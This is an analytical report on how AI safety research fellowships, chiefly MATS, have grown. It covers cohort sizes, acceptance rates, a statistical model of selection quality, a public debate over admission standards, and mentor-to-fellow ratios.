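# Cohort size and the scaling of AI safety fellowship programs

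## How the fellowships work and how large they have become

In an AI safety research fellowship, a newcomer to the field spends a few months on a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety here includes technical work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, computer security, and public policy on AI. Many of the fellowships are full-time and pay a stipend. Several have grown quickly since 2022, and a growing program has to decide on its cohort size, which is the number of fellows who go through one run of the program together.

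The best documented of these programs is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It calls its participants fellows, though it used to call them scholars. Its summer cohorts grew from 31 fellows in 2022 to a planned 120 in 2026. Almost all the information about that growth comes from MATS itself. MATS has little reason to miscount its fellows, but some of the figures are rounded, out of date, or planned rather than actual.

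### From application to extension

MATS, for example, took general applications for its autumn 2026 cohort from May 12 to June 7, on a form that takes an hour or two. Applicants chose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as empirical work, theory, policy or biosecurity. Those who passed a first evaluation then applied to streams within their tracks. A stream is one mentor or mentoring team together with its fellows, and a mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises one or more fellows, usually while holding a job elsewhere. Depending on the stream, applicants also took coding tests or work tests, submitted writing samples or had interviews. Decisions followed in late July and early August. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, which is a fair comparison because applicants want to work with particular people as much as they want a place in the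 program.

Fellows get their projects in different ways. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors in the stream run by researchers at the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at a session in the opening days, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and from the second week whoever pitched a project is its primary mentor. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, pairs each fellow with the mentor who best fits their skills and interests, and the two then settle on a project. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors set the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics.

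The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week and allows only exceptional candidates to work half-time. Each fellow gets at least an hour a week with a mentor, and messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan their work and get past obstacles. There are also two or three seminars or workshops a week. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel.

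About halfway through, each fellow writes a research plan, which must name the danger the project addresses, explain how the project would help, and list what the fellow will produce. The program ends with a symposium. MATS reports that the summer 2025 symposium had ten spotlight talks and a poster session covering every fellow's project.

Some fellows stay on after the main program for a funded extension phase, in which they continue their projects. The extension currently lasts six months by default, and fellows can apply for six more. MATS selects fellows based on their mentor's evaluation and a review of their proposed research, and it has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. The share of a whole cohort that continues is lower, because some fellows never apply. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that in an earlier round, 50 fellows applied and 36 were accepted. If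 all 36 came from the preceding winter cohort of 63, a little under 60% of that cohort stayed on. Cohort sizes for MATS and in the comparisons below count only the main program.

### MATS, cohort by cohort

No single document gives the whole series, and the figures vary in quality from row to row. Most come from MATS's program pages, including *Winter 2023* and *Summer 2023*. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Kidd and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers for the fifth cohort. The summer 2024 numbers come from *David Abecassis*, MATS's profile of a fellow in that cohort, and the winter 2026 numbers come from MATS's (2026) announcement of that cohort's symposium.

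| Cohort | MATS's number | Fellows | Mentors | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2.0 | 31 | 7 | Count |
| Winter 2022–23 | 3.0 | 58 | 17 | Count |
| Summer 2023 | 4.0 | 60 | 15 | Count |
| Winter 2023–24 | 5.0 | 63 | 20 | Count |
| Summer 2024 | 6.0 | about 90 | 40 | Fellows rounded |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.0 | about 80 | about 55 | Fellows planned; mentors from an outside count |
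| Summer 2025 | 8.0 | 98 | 57 | Count |
| Winter 2026 | 9.0 | 87 | over 50 | Mentors rounded |
| Summer 2026 | 10.0 | 120 | 100 | Plan |
| Autumn 2026 | 11.0 | no figure given | no figure given | Running September 28 to December 4 |

The series starts at 2.0 because there was a cohort before summer 2022. The summer 2022 cohort was the first with open applications and, according to MATS, the first at full scale.

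Cohort size grew in steps, from 31 fellows to a planned 120. Three cohorts in a row had about 60 fellows, and the next four had between 80 and 98, before the planned cohort of 120. Size fell twice from one cohort to the next. The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows over the same period, so the ratio of fellows to mentors fell.

The Winter 2024–25 row is the least reliable. When MATS described how it chose mentors for that cohort, it expected to accept 80 fellows. A few months later, MATS (2025) gave the size of its last two programs as roughly 80 to 90 fellows, which is consistent with that plan but doesn't confirm it. The mentor figure comes from a reader who counted 55 names on MATS's website and posted the count in a comment on MATS's description. The same reader calculated an acceptance rate of 47% from 87 mentor applications, but 47% of 87 is about 41, not 55.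 Either the count or the percentage is wrong, so the mentor figure deserves little weight.

The summer 2026 figure matters more, because the claim that MATS has nearly quadrupled its summer cohort depends on it. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors as its largest program to date, and its program page still shows that forecast rather than a final count. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the admissions data, gives later figures of about 120 offers and about 63 further applicants on a waiting list. The final cohort may differ from the number of offers, because some people decline and a program can fill their places from the waiting list or leave them empty. The analysis also notes that three streams dropped out before or during that admissions round, so the figure of 100 mentors may also change. A final cohort of around 120 is likely, but the last cohort above 90 with an exact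 published count is summer 2025, with 98.

It is also unclear who counts as a fellow in the early rows. In summer 2022, MATS ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley; the following winter, it ran for six weeks online and two months in person. Summer 2023 began with four weeks of remote training. When MATS reviewed that summer, it reported 60 fellows in the research phase in Berkeley, so more could have started the remote training. Later cohorts don't have this ambiguity because they have a single research phase of 10 to 12 weeks.

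MATS's running totals offer a rough check on the table. Before the summer 2026 program, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, about 34 fewer than the table shows from summer 2022 to summer 2025. By May 2026 it had 527 alumni, about 40 fewer than the table shows through winter 2026. Part of the gap may come from fellows who left early and from people who attended two cohorts, who would count twice in the table but once among alumni. MATS's total rose by 81 between the two announcements, close to the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort. The table is therefore probably accurate to within ten percent, though it is more reliable as a count of places than of individual people.

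Any figure for the size of MATS needs a season and a year, because some sources apply one cohort's numbers to others. In June 2026, a MATS funding page on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, still listed 60 fellows and 15 mentors for the "most recent" cohort, but those figures are from summer 2023. The page also gives the program's starting size as 30 fellows and 5 mentors, while the program page for summer 2022 lists 31 and 7. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same set of analyses as the admissions study, applies a later figure to earlier cohorts. It gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors "per cohort", which was the plan for a single summer.

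### Cohort size and yearly output

For most of MATS's history, there were two cohorts a year, so the number of fellows finishing each year moved with cohort size. If each cohort is counted in the year its main program ended, about 118 fellows finished in 2023, about 153 in 2024 and about 178 in 2025. For 2026, the winter cohort and the planned summer cohort total 207, not counting anyone from the autumn cohort.

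MATS described its first autumn program, in 2026, as part of a move from two fellowships a year to three in order to expand capacity. The size of the autumn cohort is the largest unknown in the 2026 total. If it matched the winter 2026 cohort, the total would be 294, roughly two thirds more than in 2025, although the largest cohort of the year would have grown by only about a fifth.

A program can raise its output in several ways, and these put very different loads on the people in it. The table starts with an imaginary program that has two full-time cohorts of 90 fellows a year at a single site, and applies one change at a time. It excludes extension fellows.

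| Route | What changes | Fellows a year | Most fellows at one site at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two cohorts of 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Larger cohorts | Two cohorts of 120 | 240 | 120 |
| More cohorts | Three cohorts of 90 | 270 | 90 |
| A second site | 30 more fellows per cohort, all at the new site | 240 | 90 |
| A remote, part-time round | The two cohorts, plus 300 people online | 480 | 90 |

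Adding a third cohort here yields more fellows than making each cohort a third larger, and no fellow shares a building with more than 89 others from the same cohort. But it leaves the program less time in the year to fix its methods, and mentors and staff get less rest between cohorts.

MATS's calendar illustrates how tight this becomes. Two ten-week programs fill 20 weeks of the year. The cycle that began in June 2026 includes a summer program running through August, a ten-week autumn program, and a twelve-week winter program that MATS has announced for January 19 to April 10, 2027. If the summer program also took twelve weeks, the three total 34 weeks. Admissions now overlap with teaching. Applications for autumn opened before the summer cohort arrived, MATS sent offers while that cohort was at work, and the deadline for winter 2027 was September 6, three weeks before the autumn fellows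 started.

Extensions also add to the number of fellows MATS supports at once. A summer 2026 fellow who begins a six-month extension in mid-September is still in it in mid-March, and an autumn fellow's extension starts in December. In February 2027, MATS will therefore be supporting a full winter cohort along with parts of the autumn and summer cohorts. Not all extension fellows need a desk, since about 45% worked remotely in the 2024 extension, but moving from two cohorts to three raises the number of people it supports at any moment even if no cohort grows.

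MATS added London as a second site gradually. Its leaders co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers, in September 2023, and fellows at first used it to continue their projects after Berkeley. The announcement for the winter 2024–25 program placed the main phase only in Berkeley, while the one for summer 2025 listed both cities. Most fellows still choose Berkeley. London takes those whose mentors live there and some who could not get an American visa, though MATS offers no visa support for Britain. The second site therefore adds office space and widens the pool of both fellows and mentors. New tracks also widen the pool of mentors. The two that MATS opened in autumn 2026, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to start organizations, brought in supervisors who had no place in the older tracks.

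MATS's first cohorts spent a third or more of their time online, but its current cohorts work in person unless a mentor agrees to an exception. This change suggests that maximizing headcount is not the program's only goal.

A program's growth depends on its length as well as its number of fellows. Going from 98 fellows to 120 is an increase of 22%, but if the 98 had ten weeks each and the 120 had twelve, the total time in the program rose from 980 fellow-weeks to 1,440, an increase of 47%. The workload for mentors and staff depends on fellow-weeks, which a count of alumni doesn't measure.

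### Other programs

SPAR is the clearest contrast with MATS. It is remote, allows part-time participation and pays no stipend. In one recent round it accepted about 300 people, around three times as many as a MATS cohort of the time. Remote, unpaid places are much cheaper to add, which explains a large part of the difference in size.

SPAR is the larger program by headcount, but it may not be by total hours worked. If its participants each worked ten hours a week, a figure chosen only for illustration, 300 of them would put in as much time as 75 people working 40 hours, which is fewer than MATS had in any cohort since summer 2024. At fifteen hours a week, they would match about 112 full-time fellows, slightly fewer than MATS plans to have in summer 2026.

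The same caution applies to the rest of the field, where "participant" covers several quite different things:

- AI Safety Camp brings together online teams that work part-time on a project under a project lead.
- ARENA is a course in London that teaches machine learning engineering from a set curriculum, so a larger class needs more teaching and no more research supervisors.
- LASR Labs, also in London, has fellows write papers in small supervised teams.
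- The Anthropic Fellows Program draws its mentors and money from one company.
- Astra is the fellowship of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

Lessons from MATS's growth apply best to programs that give fellows individual projects and a named mentor, because only those programs share its constraints. Doubling an ARENA class, for example, would strain different resources.

### Where size could matter

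A cohort's size is the total number of places in its streams, so a program can enlarge it by adding streams or adding places to existing ones. Either could change what a fellowship is worth. The marginal fellow, whom a program admits only because it made the cohort slightly larger, may be a weaker researcher than the average fellow, or just as good if the program cannot reliably tell its applicants apart. Every added fellow also needs a mentor's time. New mentors may be less experienced, and existing ones have other fellows and a job. Staff, desks and housing cost money, and the marginal cost of adding one fellow can be well below or above the average cost, which is total spending divided by the number of fellows. Fellows also learn from each other and find collaborators, which a larger cohort could make easier by offering more people to meet, or harder if fellows don't get to know each other.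 A program can assess its results through mentor evaluations (ratings of each fellow's performance out of ten), papers and jobs, but an extra place adds to the field only to the extent that the fellow does more than in the counterfactual, where they didn't get the place.

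## Who gets in when there are more places

If a program admits more people from the same pool of applicants, the last person it admits will be weaker on paper than before. If the pool also grows and includes enough strong new applicants, the program can add places without lowering its standard. MATS has gained both places and applicants since 2024, so its growth alone doesn't show whether its standard has fallen.

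### Applications and acceptance rates

Most of the published detail on MATS's admissions comes from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned working document dated May 10, 2026. It apparently comes from inside MATS, since it uses application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider wouldn't have. Its 31 short analyses, labeled with codes such as A1 and C7, were meant to improve admissions for autumn 2026. One of them mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give standing instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did some of the work. Several of the written conclusions don't match the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

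The application counts below come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The last column is the number of fellows divided by the number of completed applications. Where no exact count of fellows exists, it uses a rounded or planned cohort size.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | about 90 | 7.6% |
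| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | about 80 | 9.1% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | 87 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 120 | 5.4% |

Between summer 2024 and summer 2026, completed applications to MATS rose by 87% and places by about a third, so on these figures the program became harder to get into as it grew.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave a longer series of acceptance rates in the comments under his November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, including 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who began the first stage of the application. With 98 fellows, that implies about 2,280 people, of whom 1,454 finished. As a share of those who finished, the rate is the 6.7% in the table, which Kidd rounds to 7%. He didn't say which denominator he used for summer 2022, but a 33% rate and 31 fellows imply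 fewer than a hundred applicants. In an undated comment elsewhere, Kidd gave a rate of about 15% and added that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers.

The choice of denominator also affects the summer 2026 figure. That year, applicants chose specific streams only after passing a central review, so a "completed application" may have meant less work than before. The overview gives about 2,200 as the number of people who applied at all, nearly the same as the 2,210 completed applications. If 2,210 is a count of first-stage applicants, it should be compared with about 2,280 for summer 2025, not 1,454. In that case, the pool didn't grow between the two summers, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.4%.

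A falling acceptance rate is weak evidence of a rising standard. A thousand extra applicants with no chance of a place would cut the rate sharply without changing who gets in. Little has been published about who the extra applicants are. MATS reports that the share of applicants who are currently students has stayed fairly stable where it can be measured. Education level is a better, though still rough, guide to research experience. The written summary in the application analysis describes a slow drift toward applicants with fewer formal qualifications, but the table beside it shows the opposite for the first four cohorts. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, or from roughly 240 people to 360, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share drops to 8% for summer 2026, but the categories for that cohort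 add up to only 75%, so a change in the application form is a more likely explanation than a real fall in doctoral applicants.

### What a larger cohort does to the bar

A simple model shows how much a larger cohort should lower the standard. Suppose applicants' true research quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The program sees only a selection score, also normally distributed, whose correlation with quality is r. If r is 1, the score measures quality perfectly, and if r is 0, selecting by score is no better than choosing at random.

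The program admits everyone above a cutoff z, measured in standard deviations above the average score. If p is the share of applicants above the cutoff and φ is the height of the normal curve, the average score of the people it admits is φ(z)/p. Because the score is only an imperfect guide, their average quality is lower than that by a factor of r:

average quality of those admitted = r · φ(z) / p

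The result is in standard deviations above the average applicant. With r set at 0.5, it comes out as follows.

| Places and applicants | Share admitted (p) | Cutoff (z) | Average quality of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 2,210 | 2.7% | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| 120 of 2,210 | 5.4% | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| One in three | 33% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Doubling the cohort from 60 to 120 lowers average quality by 0.14 standard deviations. The drop is larger for the added people alone, because the overall average still includes the first 60. The second 60 average about 0.87, and the last person admitted has an expected quality of about 0.80. All of them are still well above the typical applicant.

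The value of r is an assumption. Doubling the cohort lowers its average quality by 0.08 standard deviations if r is 0.3 and by 0.20 if r is 0.7. The drop is larger for a program that selects well because its ranking tracks applicants' quality more closely. Better selection can also offset the effect of growth. If r rose from 0.50 to 0.57, a cohort of 120 would be as good on average as the cohort of 60 was.

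The same formula gives averages of 0.94, 0.90, 0.97, 0.97 and 1.01 for the five cohorts with known application numbers. These differences are tiny, and the final rise depends on what counts as an application. With first-stage applicants as the denominator, the average for summer 2025 would be 1.06, and the one for summer 2026 would be slightly lower.

Each of those averages is also relative to that year's applicant pool, and pools differ between years. In the model, a program that accepts one in three averages 0.55 and the summer 2026 cohort averages 1.01, but this doesn't show that fellows in 2022 were weaker. The two groups would be equal if the average applicant in 2022 was about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant in 2026. That is quite possible, because few people had heard of the program in 2022, and those who applied may have been thinking about AI safety for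 years.

### How well applications predict performance

The best available evidence on r comes from comparing applications with mentor evaluations. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. For each one, the analysis used several features of the application to predict a fellow's average evaluation. The features included a coding test score, education and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' ratings of things like publication record and motivation. The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in evaluations that the features account for. It was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, in samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. (The written conclusion that application features explain less than 25% in every cohort is wrong for two of the three.)

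The square roots of these figures give correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, so an r of 0.5 looks about right, though two biases distort the figures in opposite directions.

These R² values are too high because the analysis fitted its formula and tested it on the same fellows. With enough features and few enough people, a formula will fit chance patterns. Seven features of pure noise would produce an R² of about 0.13 in a sample of 55. The analysis used at least seven features for the two later cohorts. Assuming exactly seven, a standard correction lowers 0.34 to about 0.26, and 0.26 to about 0.15. It leaves almost nothing for winter 2024–25, where the analysis used at least three features. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, which is also consistent with overfitting.

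Correlations between application scores and mentors' evaluations are too low because mentors only evaluate people who got in. Statisticians call this range restriction. Fellows all had strong applications, and the small differences between those applications can't predict much. In the selection model, if a score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality in the whole pool, and a program admits the top 5.4% on that score alone, the correlation among those it admits is only about 0.21, an R² of under 0.05. In a sample of 60 fellows, that would be hard to tell apart from zero.

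The sizes of the two errors are unknown, so these results can't confirm or rule out an r of 0.5. A low R² among fellows is also compatible with a selection process that rejects weak applicants well.

Much the same problem affects MATS's most striking result, which concerns the CodeSignal coding test. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Its AUC for admission was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the same three cohorts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The test's correlation with mentor evaluations was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in samples of 57 to 71. In its analysis, MATS treats this as robust evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight.

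The result shows that MATS can't use the coding test to tell its fellows apart, but it is much weaker evidence that the test is uninformative about applicants. Range restriction is one reason. Another is that applicants with poor coding scores get in only if the rest of their application is strong. Low scorers among the fellows are therefore unusually good in other ways, which lowers the correlation between scores and success. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) argues that a worthless test should show a negative correlation with success under such a system, so a correlation near zero counts in the test's favor. Height in professional basketball works the same way, since short players reach that level only if they are exceptionally skilled. Two of MATS's three correlations are slightly negative and one is about zero, so even by this reasoning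 it is unclear whether the coding test is useful.

Like MATS, other programs find it hard to predict performance. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programs that train doctors as researchers and found that no measure of applicants predicted how students did in the program, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths. As at MATS, the students in these programs had all passed a demanding selection.

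To find out how well applications predict performance, a program would have to admit some people it would normally reject, or follow up on those it turned away. MATS hasn't published either kind of study. If a program can't reliably rank its own fellows by their applications, it probably can't tell applicant number 110 from number 130 either, so adding ten places would lower quality very little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to expanding from the top 5% of applicants to the top 30%.

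### Sorting 2,200 applications

Until summer 2025, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review for winter 2026 and, according to its *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, moved to a fully central process for summer 2026. With some 2,200 applicants, the old system would have required a lot of reading from mentors, most of whom have other jobs.

The new process had three stages:

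1. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and it also suggested which streams might suit each person.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. In the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems and drew about 1,680 of the applicants, roughly the top 600 went on to the streams.
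3. Applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. The highest-ranked applicants got the roughly 120 offers, and lower-ranked ones went on the waiting list. (These near misses would also be a natural comparison group for measuring what the program achieves.)

The second-stage score, which MATS calls the composite, weights research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Technical execution is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research score counts in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams, at 85% if it is adjacent, and at 60% if it is distant. Discounting even excellent researchers from distant fields may be reasonable for a ten-week project, but the discount will affect more applicants as a program recruits beyond the existing field.

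The composite score did predict which applicants the streams wanted. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the AUC for being on at least one stream's list was 0.82 across all empirical applicants. That figure is partly circular, because most people with low composites never reached a stream. Among applicants who reached a stream, the AUC was 0.68. It is much lower in this group because of range restriction, since most low scorers had already been filtered out.

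The cutoff was also less strict than the outline suggests. About 790 empirical applicants applied to streams, not 600, and a third of them came from the lower 60% of composite scores. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes into the last stage. One let in 14 applicants with outstanding coding scores, and streams ranked 5 of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 people who had only just got through on the composite. Another 118 people came in as top-ups, and streams ranked 11% of them. The numbers are small, but these routes let in some people whom mentors wanted and who had not got through on the composite.

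A stricter cutoff would therefore save mentors some reading but exclude some people they would have chosen. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting the bottom 30% or 40% of those who reach the streams, on the grounds that almost none of them have a real chance, but its own table doesn't support this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. Cutting the bottom 30% would have removed about 32 of the 130 people in the table whom streams ranked, or a quarter of them.

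The language model's stream suggestions were of more limited use. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams almost never ranked an applicant the model had advised against, but ranked only about 3% of those it had recommended. The first result is weak evidence that the suggestions were accurate, because each stream ranks so few people that almost any applicant would go unranked.

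MATS also compared its composite with one external test, a five-hour research engineering task for applicants to a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the task, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. A low correlation was to be expected because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, but the result doesn't support the idea that the composite can make fine distinctions among strong applicants.

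Language models make it easier to apply as well as to review applications. About 394 of the applicants who reached the streams took an optional test of research taste, meaning the ability to judge which research is worth doing. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* explains that the results included a "Cheated" label for misuse of AI tools. Applicants with that label scored well, but streams rarely ranked them. In this case, later human review caught a problem that the test scores didn't reveal, but human review is also the hardest part of the process to expand.

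The selection model assumes that a program works down a single list. MATS doesn't, because each stream chooses its own fellows. A MATS staff member has argued in a forum discussion that mentors rarely compete for the same top candidates, and that an extra place often lets MATS take on a mentor with quite different criteria. On this view, the marginal fellow may be a new stream's first choice rather than the whole program's 120th. The staff member accepted that the marginal fellow is probably somewhat weaker, other things being equal, but thought the effect was small.

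The summer 2026 data offer some support for this. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how 25 streams ranked their applicants. The correlations ran from −0.60 to +0.88, with seven below zero and a median of 0.20. But most streams ranked fewer than ten people. With five people and no real relationship, correlations of 0.5 in either direction are common, so much of the spread could be chance. Streams also differed by type of work in ways that make sense. Those on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while those on controlling and overseeing AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

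Who gets in depends on how a program adds places. A new stream with its own criteria can admit people the other streams passed over. A second or third place in an existing stream goes to that mentor's next choice, as in the simple model.

### The dispute over MATS's standard

The fullest public argument about whether growth has lowered MATS's standard took place in November 2025, in the comments on Kidd's post. He had argued that AI safety needs more founders and that the field should grow much faster. He considered the objection that rapid growth would dilute the field, and answered that programs like MATS and ARENA can keep their standards high however many people apply, that most talented people don't yet work on AI safety, and that a larger field would probably achieve more even if its average researcher were weaker.

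Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that a program can't simply filter a larger pool of applicants. People who want a place and think they deserve one will work to look like the people the program admits, which makes every signal the program relies on less informative. In the worst case, organized groups would try to weaken the field's judgment to get in. He gave the example of elite universities, where he sees pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

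Kidd said MATS's bar had risen with every program for four years, and he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. This astonished Habryka, who thought the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He had assumed MATS knew this and accepted it in order to run larger cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. He thought they might be better at machine learning than earlier fellows but would contribute less to the field.

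In reply, Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate and rises in mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. He rejected the claim about half the fellows, based on his own experience. He suggested that Habryka was seeing a shift from theoretical to empirical research, and said MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy but few fellows had engaged with them.

None of Kidd's indicators is conclusive. Habryka pointed out that a falling acceptance rate is what you would expect if people were increasingly gaming admissions. Another commenter made a similar objection, and Kidd agreed that the rate wasn't evidence on its own. The coding scores are doubtful evidence because MATS later found that they don't predict mentor evaluations. The average ratings for each cohort in the May 2026 document range from 7.2 to 7.5 out of ten, with no steady rise.

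Habryka found the ratings the most interesting indicator, but suspected that any increase came from a change in the mentors. If more mentors want help running experiments, and MATS finds people who are good at that, ratings will go up whether or not fellows understand the larger problem. Kidd said this was basically correct, and that more and more mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research, which he called "a feature, not a bug". He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka respects seem to think strategy can be learned on the job. Habryka agreed that it often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already care deeply about the risk.

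By this point they agree on more than their opening statements suggest. Both think MATS now selects more for research execution and less for strategic understanding. They disagree about whether this is an improvement, and more data on fellows' technical ability wouldn't change Habryka's mind.

The coding test analysis includes mentor ratings that are relevant to his concern. Mentors rate fellows on four things, including their knowledge of AI safety and how far they share the program's mission. Fellows with higher coding scores had lower ratings for mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), and lower ratings for safety knowledge in the first two (−0.18 and −0.33) but not the third (+0.05). Admissions alone could produce this pattern, since a very good programmer can get in with less interest in safety. But that would still mean that MATS trades interest in safety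 for coding skill at the margin, which is close to what Habryka believes. The summer 2026 composite also has no separate term for motivation or strategic understanding, although MATS scored applicants elsewhere on their explanation of how their work would reduce risk.

Kidd also said he would bet that the average participant in SPAR, the larger remote program, has significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow. He proposed a long-term study of graduates from several programs. If he is right, selection may be part of the reason, but the two programs also differ in hours, pay and setting, and Kidd warned that there might be many such confounders. Habryka didn't dispute the bet, and he had never claimed that MATS's selection was worse than admitting everyone.

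Besides the two main participants, the thread includes someone who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts. He guessed that quality had slipped slightly. In 2025 he had met fewer people who greatly impressed him, but also fewer who were very weak. He knew some fellows who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though he believed that most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the range of ability may have narrowed, which neither a median nor an average would show.

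That possibility matters if a few exceptional people account for most of what a program achieves. A cohort of 120 from a given pool includes everyone who would have been in a cohort of 60, so adding places can lower the median but doesn't by itself reduce the number of outstanding fellows. Habryka's argument about gaming is more serious, because it implies that the program would start to miss some of its best applicants. In the selection model, r would fall as the program became larger and more prestigious. With 120 places and 2,210 applicants, a drop in r from 0.50 to 0.46 would cancel the whole gain that the model shows since summer 2024, and nothing MATS has published is precise enough to detect a change that small.

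## How mentor supply and mentor attention change

MATS has made room for more fellows almost entirely by recruiting new mentors rather than asking existing ones to supervise more people. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, that cohort had seven mentors, who came from organizations such as OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center. Four years later, MATS planned to have 100 mentors.

### The falling ratio of fellows to mentors

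| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 or less |
| Summer 2026 (plan) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

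Two of the rows have conflicting mentor counts. For winter 2024–25, MATS reports accepting 77 fellows, and its breakdown of mentors by research area adds up to 38. The reader who counted 55 names on MATS's website was probably looking at the summer 2025 cohort, because 55 is 48% of the 115 people who applied to mentor that cohort, close to the 47% acceptance rate the reader gave. If 55 was right for the winter, the ratio was 1.4 fellows per mentor. For winter 2023–24, MATS has given the number of mentors as both 20 and 23, and using 23 would make the ratio 2.7.

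From summer 2022 to the planned summer 2026 program, the number of fellows grew by a factor of 3.9 and the number of mentors by a factor of 14. At the 2022 ratio, 27 mentors would have been enough for 120 fellows. The actual number of fellows per mentor in summer 2026 may be even lower than planned. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 applicants accepted offers, or about 1.1 fellows per mentor if all 100 mentors took part and MATS left the remaining 12 places empty. Headcounts therefore give no sign that growth has diluted mentors' attention.

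### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio is an average over mentors, and some mentors have many more fellows than others. If two mentors have one fellow and nine fellows, the average is five per mentor, but nine of the ten fellows share their mentor with eight other people. To find the average stream size from a fellow's point of view, each stream has to count once for every fellow in it:

average stream size for a fellow = (sum of squared stream sizes) / (number of fellows)

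In this example, the result is (1 + 81) / 10, or 8.2.

MATS's streams have been uneven enough for this to matter. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised 10 of the 63 fellows. Even if the other 53 were split evenly among the remaining 19 mentors, the average fellow would have been in a stream of 3.9 people, although the program had only 3.2 fellows per mentor.

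The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From summer 2024 to winter 2024–25, the number of fellows per mentor fell from about 2.3 to 2.0. MATS reports that over the same period the median fellow went from sharing a mentor with one other fellow to sharing with two, because more mentors had three to five fellows each. The winter figures were provisional and counted mentors who share fellows as a single mentor, so part of the change may be an artifact, but the typical fellow's stream probably still grew.

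Shared supervision creates a different problem, because the number of mentors may overstate how much supervision they provide. MATS's "megastream", which begins with Anthropic's pitch session, draws on dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. MATS's *Summer 2026* says some of the megastream's projects have co-mentors as well as a primary mentor. Some co-mentors are as involved as the primary mentor, while others come to meetings as needed. If the 100 planned mentors include every researcher the megastream draws on, some may supervise nobody, and others may give a project an hour now and then.

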